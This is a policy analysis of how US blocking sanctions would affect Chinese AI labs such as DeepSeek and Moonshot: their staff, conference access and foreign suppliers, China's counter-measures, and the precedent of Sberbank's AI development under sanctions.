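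The order avoids the dispute over informational materials because the government is choosing what to put on its own computers. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that the order does not prohibit private citizens from downloading or running DeepSeek's models.

It could still affect private companies considerably. Federal vendors must keep DeepSeek out of their operations, and Steptoe expects companies hoping for government work to avoid DeepSeek's models for any purpose. Enforcement will be difficult because a vendor can customise an open model and sell it under another name. It is also unclear how much DeepSeek material makes a product a "DeepSeek implementation". A small model trained on DeepSeek's answers might count, and so might a program that uses some of its published code.

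DeepSeek probably loses little revenue from the order, since vendors that run its free weights pay it nothing, but it loses potential users in a large market. If the US government applied the same order to Moonshot or Z.ai, those labs could still serve American businesses that do no federal work, and American banks could still handle the payments. Blocking sanctions on the labs would stop those payments, but people might keep using the free models.

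## Would a designation cost a lab its researchers?

A designation would probably cost a leading Chinese lab few of its researchers, because most of them seem to be Chinese citizens working in China, whom the sanctions don't bind. The lab would lose any US citizens and permanent residents on its staff, and it could no longer lawfully hire people still in the United States. The best evidence on staff comes from DeepSeek, where more than half of the researchers with known careers appear never to have studied or worked outside China.

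### Who would have to stop work

OFAC's rules on cyber sanctions forbid US persons, "wherever located", from providing services to a blocked party. An American engineer at a designated lab in Beijing would therefore have to stop work, as would an American board member, a freelance programmer in Texas and a Stanford professor who advised the lab, even for free. In guidance on its Russia sanctions, OFAC says Americans need authorisation to stay employed by a blocked entity or remain on its board. Leaving can also require a licence if it involves a prohibited step, such as selling shares back to the lab.

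The ban also covers foreigners while they are in the United States. The French developer Mistral has an office in Palo Alto, and if OFAC designated the company, its French employees there would have to stop work along with the Americans. A Chinese doctoral student in California could not do a remote internship at a designated lab.

The rules also bar US persons from negotiating with a blocked party or entering into contracts it has signed. A designated lab therefore could not lawfully offer a job to a Chinese graduate of MIT while he was still in Boston. He could sign the contract in Shanghai, but if he had a green card, he would have to give it up first.

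Foreign nationals outside the United States may keep their jobs, whether they work at the lab's headquarters or in an office in Singapore. They still run some risk, because the Treasury can designate anyone who acts on behalf of a blocked party. It would be more likely to name the lab's executives than its engineers.

American friends and former classmates of the lab's researchers could stay in touch with them, because the rules exempt personal communication that transfers nothing of value. An American could phone a researcher to ask about his children, but helping him debug a training run would be a service, which the exemption doesn't cover.

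OFAC can give American employees time to leave. When it blocked a group of Russian companies in 2018, it issued a general licence that let Americans at some of them temporarily continue work needed to maintain or wind down operations. OFAC told Americans at the blocked companies not covered by the licence that they could no longer provide services to their employers.

### What happened when Chinese chip companies lost their Americans

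The nearest precedent is an export control of October 2022, which barred US persons from supporting the "development or production" of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) reports that American export controls on China had never before applied to individuals. Within a week, the Chinese toolmaker Naura had told its American employees to stop research work. Asia Times relayed a Taiwanese report that American engineers from three foreign toolmakers were leaving Chinese plants.

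Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large memory chip maker, asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*. Its chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had already stepped down to become deputy chair. "You either give up your citizenship or quit your job," an industry executive said, according to TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*.

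TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reports that the US government later let some Americans stay at Chinese chip companies. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC and was one of the best-known Americans in the industry, was still running the company in 2025, when its annual report listed his nationality as Chinese again.

It is hard to tell how much these departures hurt, because the same rules also cut the companies off from American machines and repairs. YMTC has kept making advanced memory chips, but the companies depended heavily on Americans in senior positions. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* reports that several senior executives had worked in the US chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. Nikkei Asia estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals.

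Blocking sanctions would be stricter than the chip rule, since they cover every kind of work, including accounting and reception. But a Chinese AI lab probably has fewer Americans to lose than a Chinese chip company. AI labs are much younger, and most of their researchers started their careers when China already had strong universities and technology companies.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers studied and worked

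No leading Chinese lab publishes the citizenship of its staff, so researchers have to infer staff members' ties to America from their careers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and used the institutions named on that person's publications to reconstruct where he or she had studied and worked. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

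Of those 201, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States and only nine had stayed five years or longer.

The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, adding two papers, which brought the number of authors to 356. The results changed little:

| Authors | 2025 study | 2026 update |
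|---|---|---|
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 (4%) | 13 (5%) |

The last row is the most useful for judging the effect of sanctions. Somebody who spent a year at an American university on a student visa is very unlikely to have become a permanent resident, and Chinese applicants for work-based green cards often wait many years. The 13 long-stayers are the likeliest to be US persons, although some never will have been, and a few people with shorter stays may have been born in America. The true number is therefore probably small. (An author may also have left DeepSeek, and dozens of the authors labelled data or worked on the business side.)

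These figures probably overstate DeepSeek's foreign ties, because OpenAlex seems to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The 2025 study connects DeepSeek's authors with Pfizer, a Boston children's hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but he is known to have studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in China.

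The same errors weaken the study's finding that researchers with American experience are the most accomplished. In 2025 their median citation count was 565, against 249 for all authors. If OpenAlex merges several people into one profile, that profile gains extra citations and extra institutions, so high citation counts and American experience will appear to be linked even if American training made no difference.

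However, a lab's dependence on a few people can matter more than the average. Thirty-one people worked on all five papers in the first study, and eight of the 28 with known affiliations had been at American institutions. If one or two of the most important of them were US citizens, DeepSeek would lose knowledge it could not quickly replace. They could stay if they gave up their citizenship, but they would have to stop work until then.

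Other companies may be more exposed than DeepSeek, which mostly hires young graduates of Chinese universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, to lead its AI research. Their careers don't establish their citizenship, but a lab that recruits senior people from Silicon Valley is more likely than DeepSeek to employ US persons.

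### Journals and conferences

A designation could also shut a lab's researchers out of the American organisations that run many of the field's journals and conferences. In May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. It was concerned that unpublished manuscripts might contain technology subject to export controls. Chinese scientists protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

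A similar dispute broke out in March 2026 over NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference run by a California foundation. On 23 March the foundation published a handbook that tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter reports that the handbook linked to an OFAC page covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The wider rule would have shut out Huawei, SenseTime and Hikvision, although the sanctions on these companies mainly stop Americans from buying their securities and don't prohibit reviewing their papers.

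The China Computer Federation told its members not to submit papers or review for the NeurIPS conference. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST also stopped accepting funding applications linked to the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

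NeurIPS backed down on 27 March. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and replaced the link. But according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), CAST was still refusing in April to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assessed scientists' work, and some Chinese researchers were unsure whether to submit.

The apology would not help a blocked lab. NeurIPS has returned to its earlier policy, which, as Baptista notes, banned submissions from companies on the SDN list. A lab that the State Department sanctioned under the trade-secrets law would be on a different OFAC list. A conference might overlook that list, but the legal risk would be the same.

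American law may not require such a strict policy, because OFAC decided in 2004 that peer review and editing needed no licence. Having the lab's employees review other people's papers would be riskier, because the rules forbid Americans to receive services from a blocked party. A reviewer could argue that only his employer was blocked and that he was acting for himself.

The lab could still post its papers online, so exclusion from NeurIPS would hurt its research less than its recruitment. Companies recruit at NeurIPS, and researchers want accepted papers on their CVs. A young researcher choosing between a designated lab and Alibaba might prefer Alibaba because it could send her to the conference.

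### Would researchers leave, or stay?

A designation would give some researchers reasons to avoid a lab. Those who hoped to work in America later might worry that the lab's name on a visa application would count against them. Staff shares would also be worth less if sanctions delayed a stock-market listing. An unsanctioned Chinese rival could offer similar work without these drawbacks. Researchers already move between Chinese AI companies. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 authors who worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers, later joined Xiaomi to work on its models.

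Sanctions could also make existing staff less likely to leave for the United States. If a DeepSeek engineer moved to San Francisco, he would become a US person on arrival and could not sell his DeepSeek shares without a licence. An engineer with millions of dollars in shares would have a strong reason to stay in China, at least until he had sold them.

American hostility may push other researchers back to China. According to figures that Gordon cites, more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their US affiliations in 2021, up 22 percent from the year before. Many complained of a hostile atmosphere, and critics blamed the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated scientists suspected of passing technology to China. But these academics came from every field, some left for other reasons, and a designation aimed at one company would probably alarm fewer people than a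 campaign of prosecutions.

Beijing also takes steps to keep AI researchers in China. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. (Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018.) DeepSeek was also reportedly holding some employees' passports. The government has not published a rule on these limits, so it is unclear how many people they cover or how strictly officials apply them.

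These limits already make it harder for American companies to hire a lab's researchers, so frozen shares may add little deterrent. They also make a lab less attractive to Chinese researchers abroad, who may not want to hand over a passport if their spouse or children live in another country. Beijing might tighten the limits after a designation to protect the lab's secrets and staff, and that could discourage more returnees than the sanctions would.

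## Would other governments and foreign companies go along?

Few governments would copy a designation of a Chinese lab, but most large foreign companies with American business would obey it. China would probably forbid compliance, though its orders mainly bind people and companies inside China. A designated lab would probably lose the biggest data centre operators abroad and keep most of its Chinese suppliers. It could also look for small foreign suppliers with little American business.

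### Governments that might copy the designation

No other government appears to have copied the October designations. A government needs legal authority to freeze a lab's assets, and few have a law like PAIPA, the American trade-secrets law. The European Union used its cyberattack sanctions programme to list a Chinese company in 2020. But all 27 members would have to agree to list a lab, and training a model on answers from a competitor's model is hard to describe as a cyberattack.

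The response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gives a rough idea of who might consider joining. It probably overstates their willingness, because the allies were reacting to a war and trade far more with China than they did with Russia. The table's last column is a judgement.

| Government | What a lab needs from it | Sanctioned Russia after 2022? | Likely response to a designation |
|---|---|---|---|
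| Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips | Yes, mainly through export controls | Perhaps export controls |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Leave it to companies |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials | Yes, including asset freezes | Leave it to companies |
| Netherlands and the rest of the EU | Lithography machines, hosted computing | Yes, including asset freezes | Leave it to companies |
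| Singapore | Hosted computing, banking | Yes, more narrowly | Enforce its own laws |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Hosted computing | No | Do nothing officially |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Hosted computing, investment | No | Do nothing officially |

Allies have followed Washington further on export controls than on sanctions. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted chipmaking tools, though less fully than Washington wanted. Washington can also act without its allies' consent. Goujon and colleagues describe a December 2024 rule that extends US controls to chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain a single American chip. The rule exempts Japan and most of the EU, but it exempts South Korea only if Seoul adopts matching controls.

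The Dutch government has recently seen how China can retaliate. On 30 September 2025 it issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) recounts that China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting some parts four days later, which worried European carmakers. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November, citing progress in talks with Beijing. Wingtech has since sued Nexperia and its executives in a Chinese court for about $1.2 billion. After facing this retaliation over a company in its own country, the Dutch government is unlikely to risk it again over an American company's trade secrets.

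If Japan did freeze a lab's assets, a company running a data centre in Osaka would have to stop serving the lab or face prosecution in Japan, even if it had no American customers, lenders or chips. Matching sanctions from other governments would therefore matter most for small companies that the US has little power to pressure.

### Companies that comply without an order

If the government does nothing, a company must weigh the lab's money against the business it might lose. Suppose a blocked lab offers a Malaysian operator a contract worth $10 million a year in profit. The operator already earns $500 million a year from sites that rely on Nvidia chips, American tenants and dollar loans. If taking the contract carries more than a 2 percent chance of losing that business, the operator should refuse. Its lawyers can't promise that the chance is smaller, so it will probably refuse even if no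 law forbids the deal, which lawyers call overcompliance. An operator with one old site, local lenders and no need for new American chips might accept the same contract.

The chip companies have even more to lose. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. In 2020 it stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, because of an American export rule. Samsung and SK Hynix need US permission to send American tools to their memory plants in China. None of these companies normally sells to AI labs, so their caution would matter mainly if a designated lab tried to order a chip of its own design.

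Hosted computing matters more, and most of it is in countries that didn't join the sanctions on Russia. The Institute for Progress estimates that about three-quarters of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is in South-east Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

Malaysia's official position is that only United Nations sanctions bind it, but it also wants American chips. In an October 2025 trade agreement, it promised to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on OFAC's lists. The wording is loose, and the Supreme Court weakened the bargain behind the agreement in 2026 by ruling against many of President Trump's tariffs. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)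 reports. These disclosures would help Malaysia show Washington that it was watching for diversion. The Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its November chip rule.

Singapore is closer to Washington but has kept some discretion. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a government statement that it does not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but the statement promises action only against those who "flout our laws". Singapore has pursued server sellers for suspected false declarations, which are an offence there regardless of American law. A Singapore operator could therefore serve a blocked lab without breaking local law, but the country's officials and banks value their access to America.

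Thailand and Indonesia have shown little interest in enforcing American sanctions for their own sake. Their data centres need the same chips and loans as Malaysia's, so a large operator in Batam or Bangkok would probably make the same decision as a Malaysian one.

State-backed AI companies in the Gulf depend on American approval. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave up Chinese investments and equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain also need US licences to buy large numbers of advanced chips, so both would almost certainly refuse to deal with a designated lab. Gulf governments may not share Washington's view of Chinese AI, however. Saudi Aramco began running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre in early 2025, and it could keep using a free copy without dealing with DeepSeek.

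European policy differs from Washington's too. The EU's AI Act sets the same rules for American and Chinese developers, and regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app mainly over privacy. None of that stops a European company from renting servers to DeepSeek. But Nebius, a large Dutch operator, has its shares listed on Nasdaq and signed a contract with Microsoft in 2025 worth at least $17 billion. Such a company would drop a blocked lab immediately. (Moonshot's reported talks with European data centres would probably end the same way.)

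### Europe's law against complying

Since 1996, an EU law usually called the blocking statute has forbidden EU companies and residents to comply with the US sanctions laws listed in its annex. The statute also stops European courts from enforcing American judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the US laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. Global Times' *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order* cites the statute as a precedent for China's own rules.

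The statute's annex names American laws and regulations on Cuba and Iran, but not PAIPA, the sanctions on cyberattacks or emergency sanctions in general. The statute would give a designated lab no protection unless the Commission added the law behind the designation. The Commission has little reason to do that for Moonshot, though it would have a strong reason if Washington designated Mistral. But it has been cautious even when the target was in the EU. A year after Trump sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor in The Hague, the Commission still hadn't added those sanctions.

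Even where the statute applies, it has worked badly. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, and the Commission updated the statute's annex to cover them. Total, the French oil company, gave up a large Iranian gas project anyway. It said American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and Americans held over 30 percent of its shares. Siemens and the shipping company Maersk also withdrew. France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

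The penalties are small compared with what a company could lose in America. Telekom Deutschland cut off phone and internet services to the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli in 2018, and the bank sued. Telekom's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States, while the maximum German fine was €500,000. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told German judges to consider how much the company stood to lose. If Mistral were designated, a cloud provider would therefore face some legal risk in Europe for dropping it, but far more in America for keeping it.

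### China's orders not to comply

China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021 and first used them in 2026. According to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026), the US Treasury sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian on 24 April, the fifth independent Chinese refiner it had designated over Iranian oil. Eight days later, the Commerce Ministry ordered Chinese companies not to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on any of the five.

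The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreigners in China, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains. They can ask the ministry for an exemption. Those who disobey face warnings, correction orders and fines of unspecified size, and the refiners can sue them in Chinese courts.

The 2021 rules target foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, so they fit some sanctions on a lab better than others. Global Times' *MOFCOM issues a ban* reports that the ministry objected to the refinery sanctions because they interfered with such trade. The case for applying the rules would be weaker if an American order only told Americans to stop dealing with Moonshot, and much clearer if it also threatened Malaysian banks that handled Moonshot's rent. That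 may be why Beijing appears not to have issued a similar ban for MiraclePlus.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, is broader. It lets the government retaliate against foreigners responsible for sanctions it considers discriminatory, and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out those sanctions. Beijing has repeatedly used the law against American arms makers over sales to Taiwan, though many of these companies do little business in China.

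The private lawsuits could have more effect on banks. In 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. OFAC designated the trader in February 2024. The banks later told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Morrison Foerster reports that Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in February and March 2026 and that courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases. Haiyue is not under sanctions, so an unsanctioned supplier that never received a designated lab's payment might try a similar claim.

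In April 2026 China's cabinet issued wider regulations against foreign laws that reach into China. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) lists penalties including restrictions on trade in services and on sending data into or out of the country. The government first used these regulations on 15 May, when it forbade people to help an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. According to Debevoise, the regulations arguably extend to companies outside China, but it is unclear what those companies would have to do.

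An order would make it risky for a Chinese cloud company to cite sanctions as its reason for dropping a lab. Alibaba could still let a contract lapse or claim to be short of chips, and the Commerce Ministry might struggle to prove the real reason. But Beijing can also pressure Alibaba privately, through the many permissions the company needs at home. If the government clearly wanted a lab to survive, Alibaba would probably keep serving it and accept some risk to its American business. A large state bank would face similar pressure, since the Communist Party chooses its top executives.

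A Western company's Chinese subsidiary would have the hardest choice. Microsoft, for example, can't approve services to a blocked lab under American law, while its Chinese subsidiary couldn't lawfully cite the sanctions as a reason to refuse them. The subsidiary would probably follow American law, apply for an exemption and avoid putting its reasons in writing.

### The draft rules on trade secrets

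On 26 October, a week after the MiraclePlus designations, China's Commerce Ministry published draft rules that resemble PAIPA. They would let the ministry punish a foreign company or person for infringing "Chinese trade secrets" if the conduct harmed China's national interests or actually threatened them. The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) describes the procedure as a form of sanctions that gives the accused only limited rights.

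The ministry could ban the offender from trading with China or investing there, bar its staff from entering the country, cancel their work permits and impose fines. According to Steptoe, the ministry could lift the measures if the offender stopped the infringement or paid compensation, and Chinese companies with a genuine need to deal with the offender could ask for an exemption.

The Legal 500's *China’s Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026) notes that the draft rules do not define a Chinese trade secret or make clear whether they cover conduct entirely outside China. The public comment period closed on 24 November, and the rules would take effect as soon as the ministry issued them.

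The draft wouldn't forbid anyone to comply with American sanctions, so it would not directly help a designated lab keep its suppliers, but Beijing could use it to retaliate. A ban on trading in China would do little harm to Anthropic, which refuses to sell there, but could do great harm to Apple or Tesla. If Beijing accused one of them, that company could lobby Washington to settle the dispute.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

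China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals that other countries can't quickly replace. Rare earths go into the powerful magnets used in cars, aircraft and weapons. China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which goes into some semiconductors.

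Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and it announced broader controls that October. About three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, and China suspended the December ban and the October controls. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says the mineral controls helped make Washington back down. The licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain in force, as the analyst Bonnie Glaser says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

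China can also target individual companies. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its military list, the Commerce Ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a rare earth supply outside China. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) notes that the order forbids people in any country to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to these companies. Beijing thus claims the same kind of reach over foreigners that it objects to in American law.

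The truce has led Washington to hold back on its largest measures, such as the deferred listing of DeepSeek, but not on smaller ones. During the truce the United States designated MiraclePlus, sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba and restricted chip rentals abroad. On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later the ministry extended the pause on its minerals ban to 27 January 2027.

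Beijing may have decided that none of these measures was worth ending the truce for. It might decide differently about DeepSeek or Moonshot, since it treats AI as a national priority and several of its state companies own shares in one or both labs. Beijing could also retaliate narrowly, for instance by slowing mineral licences for a few American manufacturers. Both sides have a reason to wait, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December and the truce expires on 10 January. Washington has also just proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

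New mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat that China would retaliate by cutting off mineral supplies should still restrain the US government throughout 2027. The threat would do less to deter a designation if American companies had built up stocks or if Washington thought Beijing would impose the cutoff anyway.

### Does repeated use weaken sanctions?

Critics argue that every use of sanctions gives other countries a reason to depend less on America. Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, warned in 2016 that overuse could drive business away from the US financial system. Since then China has built up CIPS, its renminbi payment system, and a network of small banks with little to fear from American sanctions. Ayres and Tsering warn that imposing secondary sanctions, rather than threatening them, can provoke resistance from foreign governments and companies. A September 2026 law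 allows tariffs of up to 100 percent on countries that import Russian oil or gas, which adds another source of resentment.

The main reply is that leaving the dollar is still expensive. The dollar's share of central banks' reserves fell from about 71 percent in 1999 to about 57 percent in 2025, but much of the shift was into smaller Western currencies whose governments often join American sanctions. Large Chinese banks gave in to American threats over Russia, but such threats would eventually stop working if Washington never carried them out.

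Both arguments can be right over different periods. One more designation would barely change the dollar's position in 2027, and a company like Nebius would obey it as readily as it obeyed the last one. Over ten years, repeated designations could help create more suppliers that don't depend on the United States. For a Chinese lab, independent chip suppliers would be more useful than independent banks, because it already has access to small banks that Washington can't easily hurt.

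Inconsistent use may weaken sanctions sooner than frequent use. Bloomberg, quoted in Global Times' *‘Unprecedented’: China’s blocking ban on US sanctions draws US media attention*, described the sanctions system as already under pressure because Washington kept changing its mind on Russia, Venezuela and Iran. After his visit to China in May 2026, Trump reportedly said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, the last of which had been sanctioned only weeks earlier. A landlord in Johor who expected him to lift a lab's designation as part of a deal at the next summit might hold the lab's servers for a few months instead of finding another tenant.

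## What has happened to AI developers already under US restrictions?

Three AI developers have worked under US restrictions for between two and seven years, and all three still release new models. Sberbank, the only one under blocking sanctions, released its latest flagship in November 2026, more than four years after its designation. Its chief executive says it is about six months behind China's labs and blames a shortage of computing power. Z.ai and iFlytek, two Chinese companies on the Entity List, have moved much of their work to Chinese chips, and Z.ai has become a leading developer of open-weight models. None of the three is a close match for a Chinese lab under blocking sanctions, because Sberbank works in Russia and the other two kept access to their banks.

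### What Sberbank lost

OFAC blocked Sberbank and its subsidiaries on 6 April 2022 (Baker McKenzie, 2022). Anyone doing business with the bank had seven days to wind down, while Alfa-Bank's partners had a month, according to Interfax's *U.S. authorities give deadline of April 13 for conclusion of operations* (2022). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Escalates Sanctions on Russia for Its Atrocities in Ukraine* (2022) lists a data-hosting company and a computer repair business among the subsidiaries.

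By then Sberbank had lost its lawful supply of American chips. The United States imposed export controls on all of Russia on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March. The designation therefore added little to the restrictions on AI hardware.

Sberbank's managers have given different accounts of the damage. Reuters' *Sberbank's tech push shows Russia's growing reliance on its top bank* (2023) quotes the technology chief, Andrei Belevtsev, as claiming that 85 percent of vendors had refused to work with Russia but that this "in no way affected our work". A few weeks earlier, the chief executive, German Gref, had told legislators that graphics cards, the processors used for AI, were the hardest equipment to replace. He expected replacing complex business systems, such as those of Germany's SAP, to take another two or three years (Marrow, *Russia's Sberbank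 CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*). For most other software, the bank had spent six or seven years reducing its dependence on imports, a head start that a young lab might not have.

The bank also lost its GitHub account and its place in Apple's app store. In March 2026 it offered its GigaChat chatbot on the web, in the Android app stores RuStore and Huawei's AppGallery, and through the messaging services Telegram and MAX, according to Sostav's *«Сбер» создает «суверенный» ИИ* (2026). These channels were enough to build a large audience at home, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve Russia. Gazeta.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025) cites Belevtsev's figure of almost 20 million monthly users, nearly ten times as many as a year before.

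The loss of staff is harder to measure. Hundreds of thousands of people left Russia after the invasion, many of them technology workers, but Sberbank appears not to have published how many of its AI researchers were among them. Sberbank kept enough researchers to train large models. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the team's technical paper, credits eight people with preparing data and training models in the pre-training stage, and thanks other technical teams for their support. Many of those who left Russia were escaping the war or the draft, and staff at a designated lab in Beijing would not have those reasons to leave.

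### Where its computing power came from

Sberbank has two machines on TOP500's ranking of the world's supercomputers. Both use Nvidia chips and predate the sanctions. The bank presented the newer one, Christofari Neo, in November 2021 (bne IntelliNews, 2021). The listed core counts imply 1,200 V100 chips in the older machine and 792 A100s in the newer one, which together have about as much computing power as 400 H100s. Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* that all of Russia's supercomputers for training AI date from before the war.

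Sberbank probably has more than that. In November 2025 the bank, under its brand name Sber, published a model with 702 billion parameters in the collection *GigaChat3* (2025). DeepSeek reported that training V3, a model of almost the same size, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, training Sberbank's model on its two listed machines would have taken more than nine months and left no capacity for experiments or the chatbot's users.

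The bank's next model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, also appears to have been trained on newer chips. Sberbank states on the model's download page that it used FP8, an 8-bit number format, at every stage of training. The V100 and A100 have no hardware for FP8. Nvidia introduced it with the H100, which went on sale in autumn 2022, after the designation. Sberbank does not name the chips, so they could be smuggled H100s, another maker's product or rented machines.

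Some advanced Nvidia chips have reached Russia. HSE University in Moscow openly lists H100s and H200s in its computing cluster. In 2023 Belevtsev would not tell Reuters how Sberbank got its chips, or whether it used "parallel imports", goods that reach Russia without the maker's permission. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes a mixture of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian parts, but gives no source for this.

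China is the obvious supplier. Verdict's *Russia to enhance AI collaboration with China* notes that President Putin had instructed the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Gref said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, Bryanski reported at the time. He discussed the most advanced Chinese chips on a visit to China that month, but a person with knowledge of the talks later called them inconclusive.

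It isn't clear why the talks stalled. Huawei may have had too few chips to sell, since ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion of its Ascend 950PRs. Or Chinese suppliers may have feared American penalties for dealing with a blocked bank. A shortage would matter less to a Chinese lab, which could expect Beijing to favour it over a foreign buyer. Fear of penalties would be more worrying, because it could make suppliers avoid a blocked Chinese lab too.

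Russia can't fill the gap itself. In January 2026 Sberbank paid 27 billion rubles ($356 million) for 41.9 percent of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, which mainly supplies defence and industry. Russia's most advanced chipmaking plan aims for 65-nanometre circuits by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading chipmakers.

Sberbank might instead rent chips in Kazakhstan. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres and supercomputers this year, and Putin then signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, plans to install up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. With the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would have more than ten times the computing power of Sberbank's two listed machines.

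Blocking sanctions would obstruct that deal. Freedom Holding's parent company is incorporated in Nevada and listed on Nasdaq, so it is a US person and could not approve a rental to Sberbank without a licence. Russian law may also limit the deal. A bill the digital ministry presented in March would require "sovereign" models to be developed and trained inside Russia, so Sberbank could use Kazakh servers to answer users but not to train such a model.

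### What Sberbank has released

Sberbank opened GigaChat to invited testers in April 2023, a year after its designation. It published the weights of its 702-billion-parameter model in November 2025 and released an updated flagship in March 2026. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July and GigaChat 4 in November. Anyone may use GigaChat 4 commercially under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence.

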